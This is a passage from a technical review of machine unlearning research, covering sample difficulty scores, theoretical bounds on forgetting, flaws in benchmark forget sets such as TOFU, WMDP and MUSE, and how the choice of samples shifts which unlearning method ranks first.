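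These problems weaken the explanation more than the prediction, since the CUD-hard set did turn out to be harder. To show that depth causes difficulty, an experimenter would have to control where the model stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) showed in *LACUNA* that something like this is possible. They trained models on invented people's personal data and let the data for each group of people change only a preselected 5% of the eligible weights. They chose the weights in advance because it is circular to treat an attribution method's output as the true location of a fact. Their selected weights were scattered at random, but a version that put some facts in early layers and others in late ones would test the depth explanation directly.

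### Why CUD and MRD disagree

Cheng and colleagues computed both CUD and MRD for all of TOFU. A low MRD means a sample is hard, so they used $1 - \text{MRD}/2$ to make higher mean harder on both scales. The correlation was −0.27, which means that samples that are harder by CUD tend to be slightly easier by MRD. They read this as a sign that the scores capture different things, but unrelated scores would have a correlation near zero.

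The rescaling does not cause the disagreement, because stretching a scale leaves a correlation unchanged and reversing it changes only the sign. Chance is also an unlikely cause. Even if TOFU's 4,000 questions carried only as much information as 200 independent ones, one per author, the standard error of the correlation would be about 0.07.

The model's confidence in an answer may plausibly explain the negative sign. In the simple two-token model of MRD, confident predictions are more sensitive to noise and so look easy to forget. The search behind CUD labels a sample hard if its loss stays low after unlearning, which is probably more common when the loss was already very low. Strongly memorized answers could then look easy by MRD and hard by CUD. Nobody has tested this, though it would be simple to compare both scores with each sample's initial loss.

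The choice of score largely determines which samples in a benchmark count as easy or hard. Suppose again that both scores follow bell curves, which is only roughly true of CUD and not true of MRD. The hardest 400 TOFU questions by CUD would then include about 14 of the hardest 400 by MRD, while a random selection would include 40. They would also include about 80 of the easiest 400 by MRD. A method that does well on "hard" samples by one score could therefore have been tested on almost none of the samples that are hard by the other.

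The correlation can't show which score is right, and the two scores may predict different kinds of difficulty. The evidence for CUD comes from measuring how much knowledge of whole forget sets remains after a fixed amount of unlearning. The evidence for MRD, from Feng and colleagues, comes from counting the updates needed to reach a threshold, with ten samples per task. Anyone reporting benchmark results by difficulty should therefore state which score they used and check the difficulty groups against actual unlearning runs, preferably with a method that wasn't used to find the anchors.

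## What theory says about the cost of forgetting one sample

Neither MRD nor CUD comes with a proof that the samples it scores as harder take more work to unlearn. More mathematical research defines unlearning as matching the distribution of retrained models, and derives how many steps or how much noise a given sample requires. The proofs rely on conditions that language models mostly violate, and nearly all the experiments use small models. The proofs are still useful because they predict which samples should be hard to unlearn, and for which methods.

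### Rényi divergence and the worst-case price

Rényi divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If $\mu$ is the distribution of unlearned models and $\nu$ that of retrained models, the divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\mu\,\|\,\nu) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\nu}\left[\left(\frac{\mu(w)}{\nu(w)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

The ratio compares how likely unlearning and retraining are to produce the weights $w$. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero, and a larger $\alpha$ emphasizes the models where the ratio is highest. Suppose there are only two possible models and retraining produces each half the time. If unlearning produces them 60% and 40% of the time, the divergence at $\alpha = 2$ is 0.04. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.49.

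Many guarantees for unlearning come from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change the distribution of trained models, usually by adding random noise. Two normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart have a Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ equal to $\alpha d^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so keeping the divergence fixed requires noise proportional to $d$. If the most influential sample shifts the weights ten times as far as a typical one, a guarantee that covers every sample needs ten times as much noise as the typical sample requires. Because noise lowers utility, a uniform guarantee reduces utility as much for a typical deletion as for the most influential one.

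### Privacy loss for a single sample

Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, replace the uniform bound with a separate one for each sample. They assume that training adds noise to every gradient step. The per-instance privacy loss of sample $x$ over $T$ steps is

$$P(x,\alpha) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{t,\alpha}\,\ln \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[f_{t,\alpha}\big(\lVert g(x,w)\rVert\big)\right]$$

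Here $g(x,w)$ is the sample's gradient at weights $w$, the average covers the weights that training might have reached by step $t$, and $C_{t,\alpha}$ is a constant for each step. The function $f$ grows with the size of the gradient relative to the noise, and with the chance that a training batch includes the sample. For small gradients, a step adds an amount roughly proportional to the squared gradient norm. An unusual sample whose gradient stays large during training therefore adds much more than a typical sample that the model soon predicts well.

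This sum is an upper limit on the divergence between models trained with and without $x$. The unlearning method is noisy fine-tuning on the retain set, which shrinks the remaining divergence by a constant factor at each step. To bring it below a target $\delta$, it is enough to run

$$k \ge A\,\ln\frac{B\,P(x,4\alpha) + C\,\varepsilon}{\delta - \varepsilon'}$$

steps, where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ measure how far the original training stopped short of convergence. Because of the logarithm, large differences in privacy loss lead to modest differences in work. If the divergence halves every 100 steps, a privacy loss eight times as large raises the bound by about 300 steps. The formula gives a sufficient number of steps, so a sample with a high loss might still be forgotten sooner.

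To test the prediction, Sepahvand and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. They ranked the training images by privacy loss and formed forget sets of 1,000 images from the bottom, the top and around the three quartiles. They then measured how long fine-tuning took to come within 5% of the retrained model's error on the forget set. Sets with a higher average privacy loss took longer in all three cases, including with ordinary training, which adds no noise. The sets with the highest privacy loss also took longer than those picked by average gradient norm or by the confidence-based stand-in for memorization scores.

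The theorem covers the removal of one sample, but the smallest forget set in the experiments had 100. Sepahvand and colleagues also tried a bound for whole sets, but it gave the same value for sets that needed different numbers of steps. Ranking sets by the average of their samples' individual losses worked, though they did not prove that it should. For ordinary training, they also had to assume a noise level. On SVHN, the rankings at noise levels of 0.01 and 0.001 had a rank correlation of 0.70, though the ranking barely changed at lower levels.

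MRD's algorithm also mainly tracks gradient size, but in MRD a large gradient in the finished model means the sample is easy to forget. Both interpretations could be correct for their own methods, because a large gradient speeds up gradient ascent, while fine-tuning on the retain set never uses the sample and relies on its influence fading.

### Noise matched to the sample

*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses individual bounds to build an unlearning method with a formal guarantee. After training, the method briefly fine-tunes the model on the remaining data with added noise, and the amount of noise depends on the deleted sample's sensitivity. At each training step, this sensitivity is the learning rate times the norm of the sample's gradient. If training is deterministic and the loss is smooth and convex, the required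 noise is proportional to a weighted sum of the sensitivities across steps.

If training is itself noisy, the gradients become random and harder to bound. Benarroch and colleagues bound them only for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. In that case, a sample's sensitivity depends on the length of its input vector times the model's error on that sample.

They tested the method on estimating depth in indoor photographs. They used a fixed vision model to convert 38,400 image patches into features, and trained only a final layer of 1,537 weights with ridge regression. The median patch required 11 times less noise than the level that covers every patch, and 98.9% of patches required at least 2 times less. Under a strict guarantee, the depth error after unlearning was 0.8 to 3.0 metres for most of the five patches they examined closely, compared with 4.5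 metres under a uniform bound. The same method with the same guarantee can therefore lose very different amounts of utility depending on the sample it removes, which is a level shift.

The guarantee compares the unlearned model with one that went through the same training and noisy fine-tuning without the sample, rather than with one that was simply retrained without it. The chosen noise level also leaks some information about the deleted sample, which Benarroch and colleagues calculate separately. They say that extending the method to deep networks remains an open problem.

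### Random forget sets and gradient ascent

A retrained model has seen neither the forget set nor the test data. If both are random draws from the same source, it should do about equally well on them. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, state this as a lemma. For a random forget set of $|F|$ independent samples, the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set and its expected accuracy on test data satisfy

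$$\Pr\left(|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{Acc}_F| \ge \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

The chance of a gap of ten percentage points or more is below 0.1% with 400 samples, but with 40 samples the upper bound is 90%, which is too loose to be useful. If a classifier gets 94% of test images right, an unlearning method that lowers its accuracy on a large random forget set to 20% has moved it away from the retrained model.

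The lemma applies differently to the language benchmarks. In MUSE News, accuracy on the holdout articles indicates how well a retrained model should do on the forgotten ones. In TOFU, accuracy on the forget set should be compared with accuracy on questions about invented authors the model has never seen. The model can only guess at those answers, so low accuracy on the forget set is correct. Because questions about the same author are not independent, the inequality applies to author averages, and with 20 authors it rules out only gaps above 30 points at the 5% level.

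Mavrothalassitis and colleagues then tested gradient ascent, alone and combined with descent on the retain set, on nine forget sets from CIFAR-10. Three were random sets of 10, 100 and 500 images. The other six were chosen using the two main patterns in a matrix of how training images influence predictions. For each setting, they compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones.

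No setting showed any sign of unlearning on highly influential images from the first pattern. On random images, some runs of gradient ascent brought the model closer to the retrained models on the forget set, but it lost a lot of accuracy elsewhere. On images from the second pattern, some runs of the combined method succeeded without breaking the model, with about a quarter of the compute that retraining takes. With only ten random images, gradient ascent sometimes looked successful, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point, which a user without a retrained model would not know. These results show that difficulty varies between forget sets. They also suggest that the better method may vary, but the paper only shows scatter plots and does not test the ranking.

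The paper's analysis of logistic regression explains one way the combined method fails. Suppose a dataset has 900 retained and 100 forgotten samples, and one group of similar samples contains 100 retained and 5 forgotten ones. The group makes up 10.5% of the original data and 11.1% of the retain set, so retraining slightly strengthens the weight for that group. The combined loss averages each set separately and subtracts the forget average from the retain average, which gives the group a net share of $100/900 - 5/100$, or 6.1%. The method therefore weakens the group's weight when it should strengthen it, and stopping early limits this error but does not correct it.

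Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, also find that overlap between the forget and retain sets makes unlearning harder. They study when gradient ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set move a model away from its original solution. If the losses on the two sets curve in the same directions, the updates tend to cancel and the model stays near that solution. In a two-layer image network, samples that the model fits by memorizing noise have less in common with the rest, so the theory predicts that they are easier to forget.

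This looks like the opposite of the privacy-loss result, where unusual samples took longer, but the two results use different methods and definitions of success. Chang and Khanna count unlearning as successful if the model leaves its original solution, but a model can do that without getting closer to the retrained one.

### Unlearning without the retain set

Some unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and the original form of NPO, use only the trained model and the samples to forget. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that such methods cannot always match retraining. For example, a learner that stores only the smallest positive example in its data produces the model "3" from both {3, 5} and {3, 9}. After 3 is deleted, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second, but the unlearning method receives the same model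 and the same request in both cases, so it cannot match both results.

They also calculate how much information a model must store to avoid this. For $n$ samples from $N$ possible values, the ordinary threshold learner stores $\log(N/n)$ bits about its data. Near-exact deletion of up to $m$ samples requires on the order of $m\log(N/n)$ bits. If $N/n$ is 1,024, ordinary learning takes 10 bits, and allowing for the deletion of up to five samples takes on the order of 50.

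Ridge regression has the same problem. With a penalty of 1, the weight for a category is the sum of its labels divided by one more than its number of samples. A category with one +1 label and one −1 label has a weight of 0, and so does a category with two of each. Deleting one +1 label changes the weight to −1/2 in the first case and −1/4 in the second. The retrained model is twice as far from the original in the first case, even though the original model and the deleted sample are the same in both. A difficulty score computed from only the original model and the deleted sample would therefore be the same in both cases.

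No score computed from only the model and the sample, such as MRD, can distinguish these cases. If the weight starts at zero and each training step uses the whole dataset, the weight never changes, so the sample's gradient norms are also the same in each case. As in the toy model of repeated records, difficulty depends on what the retain set still supports, and here the model contains no information about that.

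The bound applies to methods that must match retraining for every possible dataset and request, so it does not rule out useful unlearning from the forget set alone. Radić and colleagues note that methods such as NPO are designed for weaker, empirical kinds of forgetting. A large language model may also have memorized enough to make some deletions possible. NPO is also usually used with a retain term, which puts it outside the theorem.

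### Easy to learn and hard to forget

Pan and colleagues found that how readily a model learned a sample was a poor predictor of how hard the sample was to remove, measured by the number of iterations needed to remove its influence. They tested small convolutional networks and transformers on CIFAR-10, MNIST digits and IMDB film reviews. The rank correlations were weak and inconsistent, at about 0.2 or less in absolute value.

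They also measure the gap over a whole dataset, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions. The first gives each sample's share of the total learnability, and the second gives its share of the total influence on the final weights. Under ordinary training, the divergence was 0.31 on CIFAR-10, 0.28 on IMDB and 0.21 on MNIST, out of a maximum of 0.69. A low value is not obviously desirable, because a value of zero would mean that the easiest samples to learn are the hardest to remove.

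These correlations are too weak to support Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the samples easiest to fit are often the hardest to delete. Their curvature analysis suggests the opposite, since high-curvature images were harder both to learn and to forget. Their more useful result is that difficulty depends on training. Penalizing uneven influence during training made later unlearning 3.0 to 3.7 times as fast, with 4% to 8% more training time and almost no loss of accuracy.

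### Which predictions carry over to language models

Most of the assumptions behind these proofs do not hold for language models. Their loss is not convex, which rules out the certified method and weakens Pan and colleagues' influence estimates. Ordinary training adds no deliberate noise. Chang and Khanna also assume that every sample's gradient is zero at the end of training, which is implausible for a model trained on most of its pretraining text only a few times. The assumption is more reasonable for a model fine-tuned on TOFU until it gives the correct answers. A bound for deleting one record is also of little use for estimating how forgetting a fact that appears in thousands of documents affects the model.

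TOFU would still allow a direct test of the privacy-loss prediction, because the experimenter controls the fine-tuning and can save checkpoints and record the gradient norm of every question. They could build forget sets of authors with low and high privacy loss, and unlearn each set twice, once by fine-tuning on the retain set and once by gradient ascent. If the theories carry over, authors with high privacy loss should take longer to unlearn by fine-tuning, but gradient ascent should change the model's answers about them sooner. Which method is faster could therefore depend on the choice of authors.

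The lower bound suggests another experiment, using invented people like those in the GPT-2 study. Two models would learn the same fact equally well, one from a single document and the other from many. The experimenter would then use NPO without a retain term to unlearn one document from each model. If the models were instead retrained without that document, only the second would still know the fact. So if NPO suppressed the fact equally in both, it would make the error the theorem describes.

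## What the benchmarks' forget sets contain

How hard a sample is to forget depends on what the model knew before unlearning and on what the retain set still supports. Benchmark designers determine both when they choose the samples. Several studies have checked these choices and found that some forget sets include facts the model never learned, some contain largely interchangeable documents, and many are easy to tell apart from the retain set.

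### Facts the model never knew

Most forgetting scores count a wrong answer as forgetting even if the model never knew the right one. One example is a score that measures the percentage of forget questions the model gets wrong after unlearning.

| Method | Known facts removed | Score if the model knew all 100 answers | Score if it knew only 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0% | 0 | 40 |
| A | 50% | 50 | 70 |
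| B | 65% | 65 | 79 |

The unknown facts raise every score and shrink B's lead from 15 points to 9, but B stays ahead, so this is a level shift. If the two tests appeared in separate papers, though, A's 70 on the second would look better than B's 65 on the first. Counting only the questions the model answered correctly before unlearning would fix this.

*Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies the mismatch between what a request asks a model to forget and what the model knows. TOFU normally avoids this mismatch because the model trains on every question it must later forget, so the researchers created it deliberately. For each of 20 authors, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ten questions and held back five others. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, either on five of the learned questions per author or on those five plus the five held-back ones. The table gives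 the probability of the correct answer.

| Questions | Before unlearning | Request with learned facts only | Request with held-back facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Same authors, learned but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retained authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding facts the model had never seen barely improved forgetting but did much more damage to performance on the retained authors. The damage looks smaller in the model's written answers, whose word overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.640 to 0.609 when these facts were added. The measured harm to a method's utility therefore depends heavily on the metric.

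Kim and colleagues explain this with a standard approximation. If $g_F$ and $g_D$ are the loss gradients on the forget set and on some other set $D$, one step of gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on $D$ by about $\eta\, g_F^\top g_D$. The held-back questions' gradients overlapped far more with the retain set's than the learned questions' gradients did. Because there are no stored answers to the held-back questions to remove, the update mostly disturbs weights that the model uses for all authors.

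The table also shows that unlearning some facts about an author had little effect on the others. When the request contained only learned facts, the other learned facts about the same authors became only slightly less likely than facts about retained authors. This is a problem for real deletion requests, because people can't see which facts a model has memorized about them and may leave some out.

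Kim and colleagues also compared three ways of building a TOFU forget set without the original data. The first prompts a pretrained model for facts about the author. The second follows the method of RWKU, a benchmark about 200 real celebrities, which prompts the target model to write about each person. The third, their own method CONFS, prompts the target model to state its knowledge, splits the answers into single facts and drops those the model does not repeat consistently.

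| Forget set | Facts outside TOFU's original set | Rise in loss on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 91% | 3.53 |
| RWKU-style | 68% | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.11 |

These percentages overstate how much was unknown to the model. A fact counted as part of the original set only if a single question covered the whole original answer. For an author born in Dhaka, Bangladesh, separate questions about the city and the country both counted as outside the original set. The three sets also varied in size, from 300 to 4,000 questions, so their contents may not be the only reason for the difference in damage.

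On RWKU, Kim and colleagues tested ten celebrities. Before any unlearning, the model's answers contained only about half of the reference wording (between 0.48 and 0.62, depending on the type of question). A score near 0.1 afterward therefore represents a much smaller loss than it would in TOFU, where the starting score is close to 1. Replacing RWKU's forget set with one from CONFS made almost no difference to gradient ascent (0.065 against 0.060 on direct questions) or NPO (0.080 with both). But refusal training, which had no effect with RWKU's set (0.521 before unlearning and 0.525 after), lowered the score to 0.368 with CONFS, probably because the questions in the RWKU-style set call for opinions and summaries, while those in CONFS and the test call for specific facts.

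### Benchmarks that fail to teach their facts

Benchmarks with invented people rely on fine-tuning to teach the model the facts. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked this step in FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench, two benchmarks for models that take images and text. When prompted for the name of the person in a picture, the fine-tuned models assigned the correct name an average probability per token of about 4% for FIUBench and 10% for MLLMU-Bench.

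They blame the small number of examples per person and the wording of the questions. Nearly all the questions refer to "the person in this image" without a name, so the model has to identify the person before it can recall anything. Their replacement, ReMem, has 100 images and 100 questions for each of 20 people, and 70% of the questions give the name. With ReMem, the probability rose to 34%, and a 7-billion-parameter model reproduced 91.5% of the personal details exactly.

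The same model reproduced 13.3% of the details before it had seen any of these people, presumably by guessing. After ReMem training and unlearning with NPO, the strongest of five methods at forgetting, it still reproduced about 21% of the details it should have forgotten. A model that had failed to learn the facts could therefore seem to have forgotten more than one unlearned with NPO. This problem does not occur on TOFU with the usual models, but it may occur on UNLamb's rare facts with the smaller Llama models.

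### Documents that can stand in for each other

Pal and colleagues drew random subsets of the WMDP forget set to find out how much of it unlearning needs. The "full" set in papers is only the first 600 articles of a much larger collection, so 5% of it is 30 articles. The table shows the percentage of hazardous questions the model got wrong. Random guessing would get 75% wrong.

| Method and subject | All 600 articles | 60 articles | 30 articles |
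|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 69.5 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| NPO, biology | 74.1 | 74.5 | 72.5 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 73.6 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 68.2 | 68.2 | 67.2 |

With RMU, even six articles came close to matching the full set of 600. Pal and colleagues call this a coreset effect. A coreset is a small subset that can replace the whole set. RMU needed 20 passes over 30 articles and 100 over six, compared with one over all 600. In each case it processed 600 articles in total, counting repeats, so using fewer articles did not reduce computation.

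Pal and colleagues also tried selecting articles by gradient size, by a memorization score and by their position among the model's internal representations, but most results fell within the range of the random draws. With RMU on 30 biology articles, selection by gradient size gave 72.6 and selection by memorization gave 69.5, against 72.0 ± 1.8 for random draws. Gradient size and memorization both predict difficulty in other experiments, but here they hardly affected how useful an article was for unlearning.

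Pal and colleagues attribute the effect to shared keywords. They used another language model to mark words related to chemistry, biology and disease, and found that unlearning on those words alone produced most of the effect. But a random 5% of the articles contained only about 14% of the distinct keywords, so the model can't be forgetting the subject one keyword at a time. Either a few common keywords account for most of the effect, as Pal and colleagues suggest, or training on any biology text disturbs how the model handles the whole field.

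These results weaken one worry about selection, because the choice of WMDP training articles hardly matters. But the test questions were the same throughout. If some of them are hard to forget whichever articles the model trains on, a test with more of them would produce a different average.

Unlike WMDP, MUSE tests the model on the text it was meant to forget, and the effect is less consistent there. On Books, NPO removed all verbatim recall whether it used 5% of the text or the full set. On News, NPO left a verbatim score of 20.5 with 10% of the text, compared with 0 for the full set. PrivLeak for the 10% subset was −99.6 in MUSE's sign convention, almost the same as before unlearning (−98.7). This is unsurprising, because the subset left out 90% of the articles that the privacy test covers. NPO also trained for about a twentieth as many updates on the subset, so the missing articles may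 not fully explain the result.

RMU's results on News varied widely. Its score for remaining knowledge averaged 18.9 over five random 10% subsets, with a standard deviation of 22.0, compared with 54.7 on the full set. Either the choice of articles strongly affects the score or the runs are very unstable, and telling which would require reruns on the same articles.

*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) found many duplicate and reworded test questions in part of RWKU. Duplicates give some facts extra weight and, like TOFU's groups of questions about one author, make a score look more precise than it is.

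### Forget and retain sets that are easy to tell apart

In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 papers on language-model unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. A method can do well on such tests by recognizing which set a question belongs to. In TOFU, almost every question or its answer contains the author's full name. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches for the names of the authors to be forgotten and replaces the answer with a refusal. Without making the model forget anything, the filter blocked 99.7% of the forget questions in the 10% split and all of them in the smaller splits, and it blocked no retained questions.

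A paired test for methods that do change the model's answers puts a forget question and a retain question in the same prompt. A retrained model should fail the forget question and answer the other. In one example, a model trained to refuse forget questions refused both. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forget questions and then corrupts the input, let both questions through uncorrupted. Across the whole set, both methods answered the retain questions much worse in pairs than alone. Gradient ascent scored similarly in both settings, though its score was lower to begin with. The standard test therefore makes refusal training and ECO look better, relative to gradient ascent, than the paired test does.

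For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget set. The original model generally did slightly better on the altered questions, probably because the new option was easy to rule out. The accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU fell by about 28 percentage points, to near chance. So RMU's small loss of utility on the standard test depends on the questions not containing the forget set's vocabulary.

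Both experiments changed the test prompts, not the forget set. They show that the usual utility scores can miss damage, but not that TOFU's or WMDP's samples are unusually easy to forget. Testing that would require more overlap between the forget and retain data during unlearning. That overlap is closer to what the entanglement score is meant to measure.

Later benchmarks changed the prompts and the data. BLUR adds combined questions for TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and a Harry Potter test. Hu and colleagues found that on BLUR, simple methods such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones. DUSK (2025) uses forget and retain documents that share some facts, and tests whether the model keeps those facts. TOFU can't test this because its retained authors share no facts with the forgotten ones.

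*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a benchmark covering four real topics with 25 facts to forget in each. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any version of its question, including indirect versions that never name the topic. Retain questions are grouped into 16 levels by their distance from the topic. For the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, questions at the closest level are about the shuttle's earlier flights.

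They unlearned this topic from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using training data from either an older benchmark or SUITE, and tested each resulting model on SUITE.

| Method | Facts remaining, older data | Facts remaining, SUITE data | Retain score, older data | Retain score, SUITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100% | 100% | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8 | 45.2 |
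| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9 | 49.8 |

On direct questions alone, RMU trained on the older data seemed to have removed all but 4% of the facts. The older benchmark also tested retention on the same questions used in training. On those questions, NPO raised the retain score from 27.7 to 76.5, but on new questions about similar topics, it lowered the score from 36.0 to 20.8.

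The training data also changed which of two methods kept more knowledge. With the topic and test held fixed, NPO kept 17 points more than GradDiff with the older data and about 5 points less with SUITE's. SUITE changed the forget and retain data together, so the comparison can't show which caused the reversal. It also covers only one topic and one model.

None of these benchmarks has replaced the older ones. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026) still compares methods on TOFU's three splits and on MUSE.

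### The same errors from altered forget data

If documents are interchangeable, a method might also tolerate changes to their text. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered WMDP's biology articles by masking 30% of the tokens, having the model rewrite them, or having it rewrite them with a hidden statistical watermark. RMU lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 63.9% to 32.3% with the original articles, and to between 31.3% and 33.8% with the altered ones. The model also got nearly the same questions wrong with each altered version as with the original, with an overlap of more than 93%.

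Because the model gets two thirds of the questions wrong, about two thirds of the errors in one run would recur in the other even if the errors were unrelated. The model also got 36% of the questions wrong before unlearning. If all of those stayed wrong and the other errors were unrelated, about 76% of the errors would recur, well below the observed 93%. If those questions did stay wrong, about 85% of the questions that the model newly got wrong with the original articles were also newly wrong with the altered ones, compared with about half by chance.

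This suggests that RMU's effect is consistent on individual questions. But the questions are multiple choice, and a damaged model may favour one letter. Two models that always answered A would make identical errors, whatever knowledge each had lost. Wang and colleagues also report no comparison with a rerun on the original articles, so it is unclear whether altering the text changed the errors. The altered articles kept 89% to 95% of the important words, so they differ from the originals much less than a new set of articles would.

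The agreement also means these runs are not independent checks of a method. If the same questions fail each time, repeating the experiment with rewritten articles will reproduce the score without showing how the method would do on other questions. It would be more useful to check whether the questions that survive RMU also survive NPO. If they don't, a new selection of questions could change which method looks better.

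## Whether the choice of samples changes which method wins

Suppose method A forgets 95% of easy samples and 30% of hard ones, while method B forgets 80% and 60%. Their scores then depend on the mix of samples in the forget set:

| Share of hard samples | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82 | 76 |
| One third | 73 | 73 |
| 60% | 56 | 68 |

If one paper tests A on the first set and another tests B on the last, A appears to lead by 14 points. If the papers swap sets, B appears to lead by 20. Testing both methods on the same set removes this error, but A still wins on the first set and B on the last.

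Let $d_E$ be A's lead on easy samples, $d_H$ its lead on hard ones, and $h$ the share of hard samples. A's lead on the whole set is

$$(1-h)\,d_E + h\,d_H$$

With leads of 15 and −30, this reaches zero at $h = 1/3$. The order can change only if the two leads have opposite signs. This can happen even when the same samples are hard for both methods. Here both do worse on the hard samples, but A drops 65 points and B only 20. Statisticians call this an interaction between sample and method.

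An interaction can change which method wins even when forget sets are chosen at random. Suppose a quarter of all authors are hard to forget, and all the questions about an author are equally hard. A is then better by 3.75 points on average, but 21% of random sets of 20 authors would contain at least seven hard ones, enough for B to win. With only two authors, as in TOFU's 1% split, B would win 44% of the time.

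Differences in method settings can also distort comparisons between papers, even when both use the same split. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) warns that baseline results in this field are unusually sensitive to each method's settings. For RMU, just choosing the wrong layer can change the score a lot.

### The same order on easy and hard sets

Cheng and colleagues ran the same four methods on TOFU's default forget set and on the easy and hard sets they had selected by comparing internal circuits. They did not compare the methods' rankings across these sets, but their scores make the comparison possible. The last three columns average each forgetting score with the score on the retain set. The paper does not compute these averages.

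| Method | Forgetting, default | Forgetting, hard | Forgetting, easy | Average, default | Average, hard | Average, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 43.4 | 33.2 | 50.4 | 60.9 | 53.4 | 64.6 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 35.7 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 54.3 | 67.7 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 51.5 | 62.1 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 57.9 | 68.6 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 63.7 |

The methods rank in the same order on all three sets by forgetting score alone, although NPO scores lower on the hard set than GradDiff does on the default set. The gaps between methods also change, with NPO leading GradDiff by 10.6 points on the default set but by only 2.5 on the hard set.

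The winner by average score changes with the choice of samples. NPO comes first on the default and easy sets, and UNDIAL comes first on the hard set, where its forgetting score falls much less than NPO's. A harmonic mean gives the same winners. But equal weighting is arbitrary, and NPO wins on the default set and UNDIAL on the hard set only if forgetting gets between about 44% and 58% of the weight. (Between about 17% and 22%, GradDiff wins on the hard set instead, by less than 0.2 points.) UNDIAL's lead on the hard set is also only 2.5 points, and there are no standard deviations to compare it with.

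The methods' ranking on forgetting may be stable mostly because some methods were run at more aggressive settings. Cheng and colleagues list model checkpoints with a learning rate of 0.00001 for GradDiff and NPO, 0.00005 for SimNPO and 0.0001 for UNDIAL. On the default set, SimNPO and UNDIAL lost about 23 points on the retain set, while GradDiff lost one and NPO three. A method run at more aggressive settings will tend to forget more on every set, whether or not it is a better method. Comparing the methods at equal damage to the retain set would separate the effect of the settings from the quality of the method.

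In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), the choice of training examples changed the ranking of methods more clearly. The experiment used two sets of 236 examples to make Qwen3.5-27B unlearn facts. One was an ordinary forget set expanded to that size, and the other was selected to include supporting facts. NPO had the best forgetting score with the first set (0.893), and gradient ascent with a retain term had the best with the second (0.936). Both leads were small, at 0.022 and 0.010.

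NPO with a retain term changed much more. Its forgetting score rose from 0.716 to 0.883, while its score for preserving nearby knowledge fell only from 0.924 to 0.891. Its rank by the average of the two scores rose from last of five methods to first. The table gives no standard deviations, so this change in ranking is plausible but not established.

### When an equal shift changes the order

In Wei and colleagues' privacy audit, whether the choice of emails changes the ranking of unlearning methods depends on the model. On GPT-2, under the loss attack, the seven methods rank in the same order on emails with random area codes as on emails with rare ones. On Llama-2 7B, the two orders are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. These rankings use the absolute value of the leakage, since over-forgetting is also a leak.

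Two methods tie on the Random set, and the correlation is 0.04 or 0.11 depending on how the tie is broken. A third method is only 0.002 behind them, far less than the sampling error. With only seven methods, even unrelated rankings would often have a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction.

Based on the signed scores, the order may have changed simply because the Minority set leaked 0.112 more than the Random set before unlearning. The middle column below adds that amount to every Random score. CFk is a variant of EUk that keeps training the last few layers without resetting them.

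| Method, Llama-2 7B | Random | Random + 0.112 | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.104 |
| EUk | 0.057 | 0.169 | 0.185 |
| CFk | 0.057 | 0.169 | 0.168 |
| SCRUB | 0.059 | 0.171 | 0.170 |
| NegGrad+ | −0.074 | 0.038 | −0.040 |
| Random labels | −0.242 | −0.130 | −0.055 |
| Gradient ascent | −0.562 | −0.450 | −0.464 |

Ranking the methods by their shifted scores gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their real Minority scores. The shift moves methods that overshot on the Random set closer to zero and methods that had forgotten too little further from it. So when the target is zero rather than the highest possible score, the ranking can change even if every method responds to the new samples the same way.

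The paper's other tables show much the same pattern. Each figure below is the rank correlation between the Random and Minority orders under the loss attack, calculated from the published scores.

| Model and data | By size of leakage | By signed leakage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, area codes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2, email domains | 0.86 | 0.71 |
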